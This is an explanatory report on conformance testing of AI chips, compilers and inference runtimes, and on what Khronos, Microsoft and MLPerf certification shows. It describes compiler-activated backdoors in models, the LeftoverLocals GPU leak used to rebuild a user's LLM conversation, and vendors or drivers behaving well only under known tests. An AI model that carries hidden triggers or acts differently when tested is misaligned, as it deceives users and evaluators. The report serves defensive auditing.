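# Conformance testing of AI accelerators, compilers and inference runtimes for safety-relevant behaviour

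## What is tested, and which behaviours matter for safety?

Conformance testing means running a fixed set of tests on a product to check that it behaves as a written specification requires. Engineers have long tested programming languages, network protocols and graphics drivers this way. More recently, they have begun to test AI accelerators, the chips that carry out the arithmetic of neural networks, and the software between those chips and a model's users. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) from companies such as Nvidia and AMD, but Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips do the same work.

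A developer evaluates a model before release, perhaps by testing whether it helps with dangerous requests, and publishes the result. Users then receive the model's answers through a compiler, runtime, driver and chip, any of which can alter an answer, expose it to a stranger or fail without notice. A safety claim about the model therefore rests partly on code that the evaluators probably never looked at. Three parties have a stake in that code: the vendor that supplies it, the operator that owns or runs the chips, and the verifier who wants evidence that it works as agreed. The verifier could be a customer, an auditor, a regulator or perhaps a foreign state.

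### One request, from model file to answer

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, with a description of the operations that use them. The file must be converted to suit the machine before the model can run. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this conversion as changing the file's format and often rounding the weights to fewer bits or splitting the model across several chips.

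An AI compiler may then turn the operations into machine code for one kind of chip, though some runtimes use hand-written routines instead. The compiler's front end merges neighbouring operations where that saves time, and its back end tunes the result to the hardware. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives a toy example in which the compiler simplifies ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0 to 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but their results can differ in the last digits because the chip rounds at every step.

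When a user sends a prompt, the inference runtime checks the request and its settings, schedules it alongside other users' requests, and splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words). It generates the answer one token at a time, caching intermediate results to avoid repeating work, then converts the tokens back to text. For each step, it calls the driver to launch kernels, which are short programs that run on the chip; one kernel may compute a whole layer of the network. The driver queues the kernels, firmware on the device manages the hardware, and the chip's compute units do the arithmetic, keeping the numbers they use most often in small, fast local memory.

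The lower layers are more tightly controlled. Liu and colleagues studied five runtimes: llama.cpp from the Ggml project, vLLM from the University of California, Berkeley, MLC-LLM from Carnegie Mellon, DeepSpeed from Microsoft and TensorRT-LLM from Nvidia. All five have public code because the researchers left out closed engines, for which they had no bug reports. Among compilers, TVM is an open-source project, Glow came from Facebook and XLA came from Google, which also designs the TPU. Drivers and firmware usually come from the chip's vendor, and outsiders can rarely read them, though some, such as AMD's ROCm software, are open. The security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in *LeftoverLocals* (2024) that even a fully open model runs on a closed stack of this kind. Documentation is also limited. Processor makers publish volumes on their instruction sets, whereas Nvidia, according to Trail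 of Bits, provides a few short tables.

Liu and colleagues classified 929 bugs in the five runtimes. About 65% crashed the engine, 13% gave unexpected output, and only 1% were silent errors. The last figure is surely too low, because a bug enters the sample only after a user has noticed and reported it. In *Testing Deep Neural Networks Across Different Computational Configurations*, Louloudakis (2025) looked for silent errors directly by converting three image classifiers between four software frameworks in all 36 possible ways. Eleven conversions crashed. Fifteen ran normally but gave predictions that differed from the original model's on 3% to 100% of the images. Changing the GPU or the compiler settings typically left the predictions unchanged. This suggests that the chip is not always the first place to look for faults, though the models were small and older, and the result may not carry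 over to large language models.

### Five kinds of evidence

A conformance test report is evidence only that a particular accelerator, running particular software, gave results that the specification allows on the inputs tested. A performance benchmark measures speed or cost on some workload, and is evidence of correctness only to the extent that its rules require the outputs to be checked.

A certificate means that a named body has examined test results or other evidence and declared that the product meets stated requirements. Gaia-X's *Certification*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure project that follows international standards vocabulary, reserves the word for third parties. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines a third party as one that is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. A consultant who works on the vendor's behalf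 and under its control counts as the vendor.

An auditor gathers information about a product or process and judges how far it meets requirements set in advance. Because an audit can examine a process, such as how a company reviews changes to its driver, it can cover matters that no test of a finished chip would.

"Attestation" has two easily confused meanings. In the standards vocabulary, as Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces it, it means issuing a statement that somebody has demonstrated conformity, so a certificate is one form of it. The computing sense is the one that matters for accelerators. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a device that produces evidence about itself, typically signed measurements of the software it has loaded, which a verifier compares with reference values. Attestation of this kind can establish which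 driver a chip has loaded, but not whether that driver works properly. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that it shows a system to be in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

Meeting a specification is also different from having permission to claim conformance. The Khronos Group's *Introduction* to Vulkan, an interface through which programs use GPUs, defines a conformant implementation as one that complies with every requirement in the specification. To advertise conformance, a vendor must sign an agreement, pay a fee and submit passing test results. Those results cover only the behaviour that the tests exercise, which may not include everything the specification requires.

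### Four groups of behaviour

Safety claims depend on four groups of behaviours: fidelity, isolation, fault handling, and reporting or restriction. No known conformance programme covers all four, and the specifications needed to test them vary widely in quality.

Fidelity means running the same model that the developer evaluated. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a lapse in unusual detail. In December 2024 the company's engineers noticed that Claude models running on TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable next token, even at a setting where the model should always pick it. The model computed its probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the XLA compiler had moved some operations to 32 bits for speed, so different parts of the calculation could rank different tokens highest. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround,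 which exposed a second bug in a fast, approximate routine for finding the top-ranked tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the routine returned completely wrong results. The symptoms changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic's usual checks, including benchmarks and safety evaluations, did not show the degradation, and the company investigated after users complained.

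There is no agreed specification for fidelity. Anthropic holds its model versions for different chips to its own equivalence standards. Chen and colleagues tried three compilers on two kinds of hardware and found small numerical deviations in every combination. A public rule requiring identical outputs before and after compilation would fail all of these combinations, so a usable rule needs a tolerance that someone has to choose.

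Isolation means that one user's data stays hidden from another. LeftoverLocals, a leak named by Trail of Bits, broke isolation on some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination because those chips did not clear local memory between kernels. An attacker who shared the machine could run a program of fewer than ten lines to copy what the previous kernel had left there. On one large AMD card, the leak was about 5.5 megabytes per kernel, or 181 megabytes for each query to a language model with seven billion weights. To read the victim's conversation, the researchers stole the roughly four kilobytes of numbers that enter the model's last layer, took that layer's weights from the public copy of the model, and did the final multiplication themselves. They had made the attack easier by replacing one of llama.cpp's routines with a better-optimised one, and they thought many cloud services were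 safe because those seldom share a GPU between customers. However, INCIBE's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists AMD's MI300X, a data-centre accelerator, among the affected products.

A specification partly covers this case. The *Fundamentals* chapter of the Khronos Group's Vulkan specification requires implementations to preserve any guarantee the operating system makes about whether one process can see another's memory. Trail of Bits concluded that several platforms plainly violate this requirement. However, it applies only where the operating system makes such a guarantee, and its explanatory note mentions device memory but not the local memory that leaked. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, recorded Microsoft's reply that the behaviour was "by design". In 2024, Trail of Bits knew of no unified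 security specification for GPUs and no portable test suite for even simple leaks.

Fault handling means that the stack catches errors or at least reports them. In one of the bugs Liu and colleagues collected, llama.cpp's conversion tool was given a broken model file and wrote a new file without warning. The Vulkan specification defines error codes for events such as running out of memory or losing contact with the device, but its core layer does little checking, for the sake of speed, and mostly leaves the result undefined when a program misuses it. Vulkan SC, a stricter variant for cars, aircraft and medical devices, aims for robust and unambiguous fault handling, according to EE World's *Khronos Group open standard covers functional safety for graphics compute acceleration tasks*. However, error codes can only report failures that something has detected, so they miss silent data corruption,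 in which faulty hardware returns a wrong result without raising an alarm.

The last group, reporting and restriction, covers functions that tell an outside party about a chip's use or limit that use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses trustworthy reports of how much computation a training run used, checks on a chip's location, and offline licensing, under which a chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. The paper treats these as proposals with open research questions, so a conformance test would first need a specification to test against. With fidelity or isolation, the concern is usually the vendor's code, whereas someone who wants to under-report a training run is more likely to be the operator, who has physical access to the chip and can tamper with it.

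### Why "never" is harder to test than "does"

Some requirements apply to a specific situation that a tester can create. To check whether a driver returns the right error code when memory runs out, for example, a tester can use up the memory and see what the driver returns, and that one observation settles the case. Other requirements, such as "This chip never shows one user's data to another", cover every input, every order of events and every state the machine can reach. A single violation disproves a requirement of this kind, but testing can't prove that it holds, however many tests pass.

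Trail of Bits' test for LeftoverLocals, a leak through GPU local memory, shows that detecting a leak is stronger evidence than failing to detect one. A writer program filled local memory with a marker value such as 123, and a listener program looked for that value. Finding it proved a leak. The researchers found only zeros on their Imagination GPU, but this proved little, because Google later saw the leak on other Imagination GPUs.

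Testers sometimes replace a requirement that something must never happen with a check that the system does something to prevent it. For example, instead of testing whether data can leak, they test whether the driver wipes local memory after each kernel. This is much easier to check, but it can miss leaks. The open-source Mesa driver for AMD chips would have passed this test and still leaked data, because it wiped the memory with a separate kernel, and an attacker's kernel could enter the queue between the computation and the wipe.

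For fidelity, Chen and colleagues put the problem in symbols. Write M(x) for the original model's scores on input x and C(x) for the compiled model's. Users would like both to choose the same answer for every possible input:

argmax M(x) = argmax C(x) for all x in X.

Testers can't try every x, so they check the equation on a finite sample of X. Chen and colleagues did this with 100 random inputs per model, and the answers agreed every time. But when a model's two highest scores are nearly equal, a tiny numerical deviation can swap them. By searching for such inputs, they found triggers that changed the prediction after compilation in 31 of the 100 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. They also built models in which a trigger had no effect before compilation but worked every time afterwards, while ordinary inputs gave the same answers before and after.

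Random testing can find common faults but usually misses very rare ones. If a fault affects a fraction p of inputs, then n independent random tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Another of Anthropic's three bugs at first sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. Even if each of those requests had gone visibly wrong, 100 random tests would have missed the problem about 45% of the time, though 1,000 would almost certainly have found it. If a fault is triggered by only one input in a billion, a million random tests miss it 99.9% of the time. That rarity in ordinary traffic offers no protection if an attacker can choose when to use the trigger.

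### Three vendors

How useful a test is therefore depends on who wrote the code and what they wanted. The simplest case is an honest vendor whose code has bugs. The vendor wants to find its mistakes, and its code does not treat testers differently from other users, except by accident. The compiler episode at Anthropic is an example. Anthropic sent Google's compiler engineers a small program that reproduced the fault and worked with them on a fix. With such a vendor, running more tests, and more varied ones, steadily helps.

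A second vendor lowers quality to save money. Its runtime might switch to lower-precision arithmetic when demand is high, in the hope that no customer will notice. Anthropic thought it necessary to state that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Users can't easily check such a statement, because a slightly worse answer looks much like ordinary variation. This vendor saves money only by degrading a large share of its traffic, so p is high, and it won't spend more on concealment than it gains. It still has a strong incentive to behave well during a test it knows about.

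The third vendor deceives on purpose, perhaps under orders from a government. It may need its code to misbehave only once, on a trigger that no one else knows, and it can make p as small as it likes. Chen and colleagues' compiled backdoors are a working example of the technique, although in that case the attacker was the model's supplier, not the compiler's vendor. A dishonest driver vendor would find it even easier to deceive a tester, because its own code returns the error codes, memory contents and usage counts that the tester reads.

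## How do graphics and driver certification programmes work, and what does a pass show?

The longest record of testing GPU software comes from graphics. The Khronos Group, a consortium whose members include most GPU makers, publishes the specifications for Vulkan, OpenGL and OpenCL and decides which products may use those names. Microsoft runs a separate programme for Windows drivers of all kinds. Neither organisation designed its programme for AI, and most AI software in data centres uses Nvidia's CUDA or AMD's ROCm rather than the Khronos standards. But the same companies write the drivers for graphics and for AI, often for closely related chips, so these programmes are probably the best guide to how a conformance scheme for accelerators would work.

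### How a driver earns the Vulkan name

A company becomes an "adopter" by signing Khronos's agreement and paying a fee, which covers unlimited product submissions. Under version 31 of Khronos Group's *Conformance Process* (2024), the first year costs $95,000 for Khronos members and $120,000 for others, and each renewal costs $60,000 and $75,000 respectively. Khronos has since introduced an annual subscription for OpenCL that does not appear in version 31, so a later version probably exists and some of the rules may have changed.

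Fees on this scale would shut out volunteers, so Khronos has admitted, free of charge, the X.Org Foundation, which supports open-source graphics software. A freedesktop.org guide titled *Khronos* explains how developers of community drivers can submit results through the foundation.

The adopter then downloads the Vulkan Conformance Test Suite. Its source code is public, and Khronos Group's *Vulkan CTS* invites anyone to contribute a test. The adopter, rather than Khronos, ports the tests, runs them and collects the results. Porting means adapting the parts that depend on the operating system, such as the code that opens a window. Khronos Group's *Vulkan CTS README*, the suite's manual, permits these changes if the adopter explains each one. If a test has a bug, the adopter can use a corrected version once Khronos has accepted the correction into the public suite.

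Other changes need a waiver, which is meant to deal with a mistake in the tests. The adopter describes the suspected bug, changes the test and submits both the description and the new code. An adopter may not rewrite a test to avoid a fault in its own driver. However, the test program also accepts a file of waived tests that only a particular vendor's device will skip, which suggests that some waivers concern the limitations of one product.

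The adopter must run a fixed list of tests with a restricted set of options. To save time, it can split the list into as many as 16 parts and run them on different devices, if the devices all represent the same product. Every test must finish with one of five result codes: pass, not supported, quality warning, compatibility warning or waiver. Much of Vulkan is optional, and a driver that lacks an optional feature can return "not supported" and still pass overall. Two conformant products may therefore have had rather different amounts of testing.

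Finally, the adopter uploads the test logs, a record of exactly which copy of the tests it used, any changes it made to them, and a short statement naming the product, processor and operating system. Khronos allows almost nothing else in the package, which includes neither the driver's source code nor the compiled driver.

### Review by competitors

Khronos emails the other adopters when a submission arrives, and they have 30 days to examine it. Khronos members who have signed a licence for the test code may also examine it. Intel's engineers, for example, can go through Nvidia's logs, and they have the expertise and a commercial reason to look for mistakes. The Vulkan working group can vote to end the review early.

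A reviewer can object that the results do not meet the pass criteria, that the adopter altered a test improperly or misreported a result, or that the submission claims products it does not cover. The working group then appoints a committee of at least five reviewers, which cannot include the company under review. One reviewer contacts the company, which can correct its submission and start the review period again. If the two sides disagree, the committee votes, and half the votes are enough to demand a correction. The company can appeal to the Khronos board.

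The committee must settle the objection or extend the review before time runs out; otherwise, the submission succeeds. This default is sensible for a trade association, since a competitor could otherwise delay a product launch simply by objecting to it. It would be a poor default for a safety certificate, because a driver would pass if a reviewer asked whether it leaked memory between users and the committee did not answer in time.

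### What reviewers could see of a back door

The grounds for objection include "inappropriate promotion of back doors", a term Khronos Group does not define. The same clause mentions non-conformance and the specification's standing in the industry. Its drafters therefore probably meant vendors advertising a way around the standard, such as a faster mode that ignores some of its rules, rather than the hidden malicious code that would worry a verifier.

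Reviewers would struggle to find hidden code in the materials they receive. They could spot a suspicious change to a test, an unexplained waiver, or an advertised feature that the driver reports as missing. But Khronos requires adopters to switch off the logging of images and of the source code of shaders, the small programs that an application sends to the GPU, so the logs contain mostly result codes and messages. They would not reveal a back door that no test triggers, or a driver that recognises the tests and behaves well only for them, as some graphics drivers have done with benchmarks.

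As a safeguard, a determined reviewer can run the public tests, or any other program, on the product, but only once it is on sale. In October 2022, Tom's Hardware's *AMD's RDNA 3 GPUs Gain Vulkan 1.3 Compliancy* reported that two AMD entries on the list of conformant products appeared only as "Undisclosed Product" because AMD had not yet announced the chips. Competitors presumably had only the logs to examine during the review of those chips.

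### The trademark as a sanction

A vendor that skips the process can still sell its chip, but it can't use the Vulkan name or logo to promote it. Under Khronos Group's *Adopters Agreement* (2024), the trademark owner can order a company that has not passed the tests to stop using the trademark immediately. Khronos can also end the agreement if a company does not fix a serious breach within 30 days. Patent protection gives vendors another reason to conform. Adopters can exchange licences to the patents that the standard makes unavoidable, but a product is covered only while it conforms.

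Other terms protect the vendor. The vendor promises only that its information is accurate to the best of its knowledge. The test results it submits are confidential, and Khronos agrees not to comment publicly on a product without the vendor's written approval, except to list it as conformant. A customer or regulator can therefore see that a product is listed but has no right to see the test results.

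Khronos also promises that changes to the tests will not cancel a pass it has already granted. If researchers discover a new kind of leak and Khronos adds a test for it, products that have already passed keep that status even if they would fail the new test. New submissions can also use the older tests until Khronos withdraws them, and for Vulkan it must give at least 180 days' notice before doing so.

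### How one pass covers many products

One GPU design may appear in dozens of cards, and its driver may change every month, so testing every combination would be very expensive. Khronos Group therefore lets a pass for one product cover similar products. For an ordinary Vulkan driver, the new product must use the same chip or a variant with the same accelerator core, though the number of cores may differ. It must also use a driver that the vendor has built from the same source code, and run the same operating system or a derivative of it. Minor revisions to the chip, driver or operating system are acceptable if every test that passed before still passes.

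A driver with minor revisions keeps the original product's certification if it passes every test that the original product passed. The vendor judges whether it does, and the process does not require the vendor to upload new logs for a driver update. A company that builds another company's chip into its own product can rely on that company's pass by submitting the number of the earlier submission, a list of products and its own contact details. Reviewers then have seven days to object.

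This rule suits its original purpose. If an update makes a game render wrongly, and a test in T covers that case, the vendor can no longer claim conformance for the updated driver. But behaviour that T does not test can change. An update that stopped the driver from wiping memory between programs would meet the condition as long as no test checked for leftover data. So would an update with a hidden trigger like those Chen and colleagues built into compiled models. The only other limit is the word "minor", which Khronos does not define.

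WebGL, which gives web pages access to the GPU, has stricter pass criteria. Under Khronos Group's *Rules for Claiming a Conformant WebGL Implementation*, a browser must pass every test on at least two GPUs from different vendors, on every operating system it is meant to support. Khronos grants no exceptions for failed tests, because even one failure may point to a serious security problem. This caution makes sense because anyone can put a program on a web page.

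The carry-over rule for WebGL is looser. Once a browser has passed on an operating system with GPUs from two vendors, Khronos counts it as conformant on that system with any GPU. If a new graphics driver later breaks some of the tests, the browser can keep offering WebGL while its maker works with the GPU vendor on a fix. The maker can't claim conformance to the next version of the test suite until the problem is gone.

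### What public tests have achieved

The Khronos system has worked well as a way of making products compatible. When Khronos released Vulkan 1.4 in December 2024, CNX Software's *Vulkan 1.4 3D graphics and compute API released* (2024) reported that AMD, Arm, Imagination, Intel, Nvidia, Qualcomm and Samsung already had drivers that passed the tests. Drivers from Mesa, an open-source project, had passed on hardware from five companies, including Apple. According to Mesa's *Conformance Testing*, its driver teams each submit results for particular hardware on a particular operating system, and the project as a whole does not hold a certificate. A programmer can now write an application to one specification and reasonably expect it to run on all these products.

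Public tests have also helped people outside the vendors. Khronos made its OpenGL tests open source in January 2017, and Architosh's *Khronos places OpenGL and OpenGL ES conformance tests into open source* (2017) quotes Brian Paul, one of Mesa's founding contributors, predicting better open and proprietary drivers. Turnip, an open-source driver for Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs, is a good example of the improvement he predicted. Its developers had no hardware documentation, and the test suite seems to have partly made up for that. In Igalia's *Turnip is Vulkan 1.1 Conformant*, one of them recalls starting from the list of failing tests and fixing the faults behind them, while two others kept improving the tests.

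Vendors sometimes help such projects. Arm made the official submission for PanVK, an open-source driver for one of its GPUs, as Faye-Lund reported in *PanVK reaches Vulkan 1.2 conformance on Mali-G610* (2025). The software company LunarG took ten months to build a conformant Vulkan 1.3 driver on top of Apple's Metal interface, according to Khronos Group's *LunarG Achieves Vulkan 1.3 Conformance with KosmicKrisp on Apple Silicon*. Some chips now have drivers from two independent teams, so a verifier can compare the two drivers.

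The reviewers' contribution is harder to judge because test results are confidential, so outsiders can't count how many submissions competitors have sent back. Still, knowing that a rival may read the logs probably discourages careless reporting.

### Bugs that fixed tests miss

Each conformance test is a fixed program, but a driver's compiler must also handle shaders that nobody has written yet. *Automated Testing of Graphics Shader Compilers* (Donaldson, Evrard and colleagues, 2017) described a tool, later known as GraphicsFuzz, that tests compilers on new shaders. Nobody knows exactly what picture a complicated shader should produce, because the standard leaves some rounding open, so the tool starts with a working shader and makes changes that should not affect the picture, such as adding code that never runs or putting a statement inside a loop that runs once. If the picture changes noticeably,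 the compiler has probably made a mistake. The tool then undoes as many changes as it can while keeping the fault, so that engineers have less code to study.

The researchers tested 17 combinations of GPU and driver from seven GPU designers and found more than 60 bugs, with at least one in every combination. Many of the bugs only corrupted the image, but one let a malicious web page capture the contents of other browser tabs, and another let a web page crash Windows 10. The study covered OpenGL drivers and did not set out to survey conformant products, but most of the designers regularly took part in the Khronos programme.

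Google bought the researchers' company in 2018. In *Putting Randomized Compiler Testing into Production* (2020), Donaldson, Evrard and Thomson explained how they had since turned bugs found by the tool into new tests for the Vulkan suite. The new tests make later passes more informative, but they also show that drivers could pass the earlier suite with those bugs in them. The suite now has an experimental mode that rewrites shaders with an optimiser before running them, but it is off by default, and the instructions for official runs do not require it.

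A test can also check the right rule but under conditions too mild to expose a violation. This is a particular problem for a GPU's memory model, the rules about when one thread of a program sees what another has written. Suppose one thread stores a result and then sets a flag, while a second thread checks the flag and then reads the result. With the right synchronisation instructions, the second thread must never see the new flag together with the old result. A faulty chip or compiler might break this rule once in millions of attempts, and only when the GPU is busy, so a test that never creates those conditions will pass the faulty product.

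In *MC Mutants* (2023), Levine, Guo and colleagues offered a way to judge such tests. They alter a test so that the forbidden result becomes legal, for example by removing the synchronisation, and then check whether the test setup can produce that result. A setup that can't produce the result even when the rules allow it would be unlikely to catch a real violation. The setup's mutation score is the proportion of altered tests in which the result appears. A perfect score is not always possible, because some hardware is stricter than the rules require.

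The researchers used these scores to improve their setup, which made testing about a thousand times faster than in earlier work. They tested GPUs from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple and found two bugs in implementations of WebGPU, a newer way for web pages to use the GPU. The official WebGPU conformance suite has since adopted the method. A certification body could use a similar method and publish a mutation score with each pass, so that a verifier would know how thorough the tests were.

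### LeftoverLocals and the conformance badge

Apparently no test existed for LeftoverLocals, the leak through GPU local memory. Trail of Bits itself saw the leak on devices from three of the seven vendors whose GPUs it tested. On AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XT, the leak came to 181 megabytes per query because the card has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, and the spy program could copy all of it once for each of the language model's roughly 33 layers.

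The Vulkan specification did not explicitly require vendors to clear this memory. It also does not guarantee that the GPU's main memory will contain zeros when a program first receives it, according to Khronos Group's *VK_EXT_zero_initialize_device_memory*. Vulkan 1.3 includes a feature that lets a program start with its own local memory set to zero, but an attacker trying to read leftover data would not use it.

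The remaining rule requires drivers to preserve the operating system's memory guarantees. The Khronos Group applies it even to programs that use Vulkan incorrectly, as a spying program does when it reads local memory before writing to it. Where the operating system guarantees that one process cannot see another's data, the vendor must therefore keep that data from appearing in local memory, but does not have to do so by clearing the memory. The attack on the language model used OpenCL, which the Vulkan rule does not cover, but CERT/CC confirms that the leak was also visible through Vulkan and Metal.

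Affected products almost certainly held conformance marks. KitGuru's *AMD RDNA 3 GPUs support Vulkan 1.3* dates the listing of AMD's RDNA 3 family to 13 October 2022, about 15 months before Trail of Bits announced the leak. The listing did not name a card, but the affected RX 7900 XT belongs to that family. The carry-over rule lets one pass cover chips with the same core.

AMD was also among the vendors with Vulkan 1.4 passes in December 2024. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* lists a June 2025 driver as containing the mitigation for RX 7000 cards on Windows. The mitigation is a mode that stops processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears the GPU's registers between them. AMD expects it to slow down some workloads and leaves it off by default. An owner who doesn't know about the mode may therefore have a conformant, up-to-date driver that still leaks data.

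WebGPU has a stricter rule, which requires local memory to be set to zero before a program can read it. When Trail of Bits ran a WebGPU version of its listener on vulnerable devices, it read only zeros. The extra checks slow programs down, and a compiler bug could undo them, so the researchers would prefer vendors to fix the problem at a lower level, such as in the driver. Khronos learned of the leak in September 2023 and helped to coordinate the response. Its president said it was considering changes to its specifications and conformance tests. A basic test would not be hard to write, since Trail of Bits has already published programs that check for the leak through Vulkan and OpenCL.

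### What Microsoft's signature means

Khronos controls the use of a name, but Microsoft can stop a driver from loading. Since 2016, Windows 10 has generally refused to load new kernel-mode drivers, which have deep access to the machine, unless Microsoft has signed them. The rule has exceptions, such as computers with Secure Boot protection turned off.

Under the Windows Hardware Compatibility Program, the vendor also does its own testing. It installs Microsoft's Hardware Lab Kit on its machines, runs the tests for its type of device, and uploads the results with the driver. Microsoft checks the results and signs the driver. The tests mainly cover compatibility and reliability, such as whether the computer can sleep and wake without crashing. Microsoft also offers a shorter route called attestation signing, in which the vendor submits a driver without test results. Microsoft signs the driver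 but gives no assurance that it works well. This kind of attestation does not involve a device measuring its own software.

A signature therefore shows that a registered account submitted this exact file and that Microsoft accepted it, but the driver may still be harmful. In June 2021, Karsten Hahn of the German security company G Data reported that a Microsoft-signed driver called Netfilter was contacting a server in China and could redirect internet traffic. Hahn's team had at first suspected a false alarm because the signature was valid. Microsoft confirmed that someone had submitted the driver through the compatibility programme and said it had no evidence of a stolen signing certificate, so the attackers had apparently obtained the signature by applying for it. According to Microsoft, they were targeting online gaming in China, and the driver let them disguise their location.

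Reliability tests would probably have missed this, since a malicious driver can install, run and sleep as reliably as any other. In another case, in December 2022, Microsoft suspended several developer accounts after security companies found that attackers were using other drivers that Microsoft had signed.

However, Microsoft was in a better position to respond than Khronos would have been. It had a copy of the Netfilter driver and knew which account had submitted it, so it could suspend the account, examine the account's other submissions and update its antivirus software to detect the malware. Khronos does not receive a copy of the driver and cannot stop one from running. It could withdraw the right to use the Vulkan name, but the driver would keep working on every machine that already had it.

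## What tests do AI accelerators, compilers and runtimes face today?

Engineers test AI chips mainly by running a model, or a single operation such as a matrix multiplication, and checking that the output is close enough to that of an implementation they trust. Most existing suites test little beyond this fidelity. MLPerf, an industry speed benchmark, also has rules and tests against cheating. A newer scheme for Kubernetes, the software that schedules work across many data centres, certifies that a platform offers certain features.

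### Comparing a chip with a trusted answer

LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite, is Google's runtime for phones and other small devices. A chip maker that wants LiteRT to use its accelerator can test it with Google's *LiteRT Accelerator Test Suite (ATS)*. The suite runs 12 ready-made models on the accelerator with random inputs and compares the outputs with those of LiteRT's CPU code. The models include image classifiers, an object detector and a small speech recogniser, but no chatbot. The suite also records speed and can generate tests of single operations with random inputs and settings.

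The chip maker can exclude ATS tests by name, cap the number that run, and decide whether a test that runs out of time counts as a failure. These options are sensible for an engineer chasing one bug but would be a weakness in a certification scheme. Google presents ATS as a development tool and issues no certificate for passing. ATS also can't catch errors made in converting a model to LiteRT's file format, because it starts with models already in that format. Louloudakis found that conversion can silently introduce errors into image classifiers.

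Android once had a more formal system. Its Neural Networks API let apps use accelerators through vendors' drivers, and Google's tests compared those drivers' outputs with expected answers. Other tests gave drivers malformed models and checked that the drivers rejected them with the right error code. The tests were part of the suites that phone makers must pass to ship Google's apps, so a failure could delay a product. Google deprecated the API in Android 15, released in 2024.

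ONNX is an open file format for moving models between frameworks. Its maintainers publish a small test model for almost every operation, with inputs and expected outputs that they mostly compute in plain Python. Anyone who writes a runtime for ONNX can run these tests, but there is no certificate for passing them. A working group is preparing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-critical systems.

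Arm's TOSA, a specification of basic operations for neural networks, defines correct results more tightly. Integer results must match Arm's reference model exactly, and floating-point results must stay within error bounds that depend on the operation. The chip or compiler maker generates the tests with Arm's tools and runs them itself.

WebNN, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard, lets web pages run neural networks on the user's hardware. Its tests are part of the public suite that browser makers share for all web standards. Some tests list inputs, expected outputs and a tolerance, and others check that the browser rejects invalid models. Results for each test, including failures, are public, so outsiders can learn more about a browser's WebNN support than about a Vulkan driver whose test logs Khronos keeps confidential. However, the test machines can represent only a few of the chips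 people own.

Makers of new data-centre chips can reuse the tests of the frameworks they want to support. PyTorch's developers wrote many of their operator tests to run on any device with a suitable backend, usually with CPU results as the reference. The XLA compiler also has an open test suite. Bjarke Roune, who led the software work on Google's TPUv3 chip, suggests in *Testing and Benchmarking of AI Compilers* that hardware makers consider writing an XLA backend to run its tests, even if they have no other use for XLA.

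All these suites need a tolerance, and most of their tests cover one operation at a time. Testing operations separately makes a fault easy to locate but leaves out much of what happens in a busy server. Anthropic traced some wrong results to XLA's approximate top-k routine. They appeared only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the symptoms changed with the operations that ran before and after the routine, so a test of the routine alone could easily have passed.

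### MLPerf and answers the chip did not compute

MLPerf Inference measures how fast a system runs trained models. MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmark, publishes the results. Vendors use these results to sell hardware, so they have a reason to cheat. The benchmark's rules are probably the most developed attempt to stop AI vendors from gaming a test.

MLPerf's LoadGen program sends the queries and times the replies. In accuracy mode, it runs the whole data set and records every answer for scoring. In performance mode, it normally discards the answers, because recording them would slow the system down. A dishonest submitter could therefore compute answers carefully in accuracy mode and return meaningless ones quickly in performance mode. The compliance tests are meant to catch this and similar tricks. Submitters run the tests themselves and upload the logs, and MLPerf promises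 only "a basic level of compliance" with some of the rules.

TEST01 checks that the answers in performance mode are real. LoadGen records a random sample of them during a performance run, and a script compares the sample with the answers from accuracy mode. Even legitimate answers may not match exactly, because rounding can vary between runs, so a submitter whose answers fail the comparison can provide accuracy scores for both sets instead.

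MLPerf's TEST04 checks whether a system is caching its answers. A system that does so can reply almost instantly to a repeated query, which would inflate its measured speed on a small test set. The test sends repeated queries and measures whether the system speeds up suspiciously. By 2025, MLPerf required it for only three of the 12 models on its list.

TEST05 changes the random seed that determines the order of the queries. A system tuned to the official order would slow down under a different one. MLPerf's 2024 rules still required TEST05 for several models, but the 2025 list omits it, possibly because under the submission rules organisers release the official seeds only a week before the deadline, which leaves little time to exploit them.

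TEST06 applies to large language models, whose speed MLPerf measures in tokens per second. A submitter could inflate this figure by padding answers with extra end-of-text markers, so the test allows at most one per answer. It also checks that the reported number of tokens matches the number produced, and that the first token, which the system reports separately for timing, matches the first token of the answer. TEST06 does not check the quality of the answers, yet it was the only compliance test that the 2025 list required for Llama and Mixtral models. The list required none for GPT-J, an older language model.

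MLCommons (2026) filled part of this gap in version 6.0 when it added GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For the first time, the benchmark used different data for speed and accuracy. Systems summarise medical articles in the speed test and solve hard problems in mathematics, science and programming in the accuracy test. TEST07 sends the science questions while the system is in performance mode and marks the answers. TEST09 checks that the average length of the summaries is within 10% of the reference implementation's, since shorter summaries take less time to generate.

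Together these tests would catch a system that used a model needing less compute for everything in performance mode, if that model did noticeably worse on the science questions. They might miss a system that recognised the medical articles and used the lesser model only for those, because neither test would grade the content of summaries that had the right length.

The accuracy targets are also fairly coarse. A GPT-OSS system must score at least 82.92% on a mathematics competition, 74.95% on graduate-level science and 84.68% on programming. A submitter can round the weights to fewer bits, and the rounded model might get different questions right but the same total score. The three tests also don't measure whether the model still refuses dangerous requests, so a system could qualify even if rounding had weakened its refusals.

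### Review and audits among competitors

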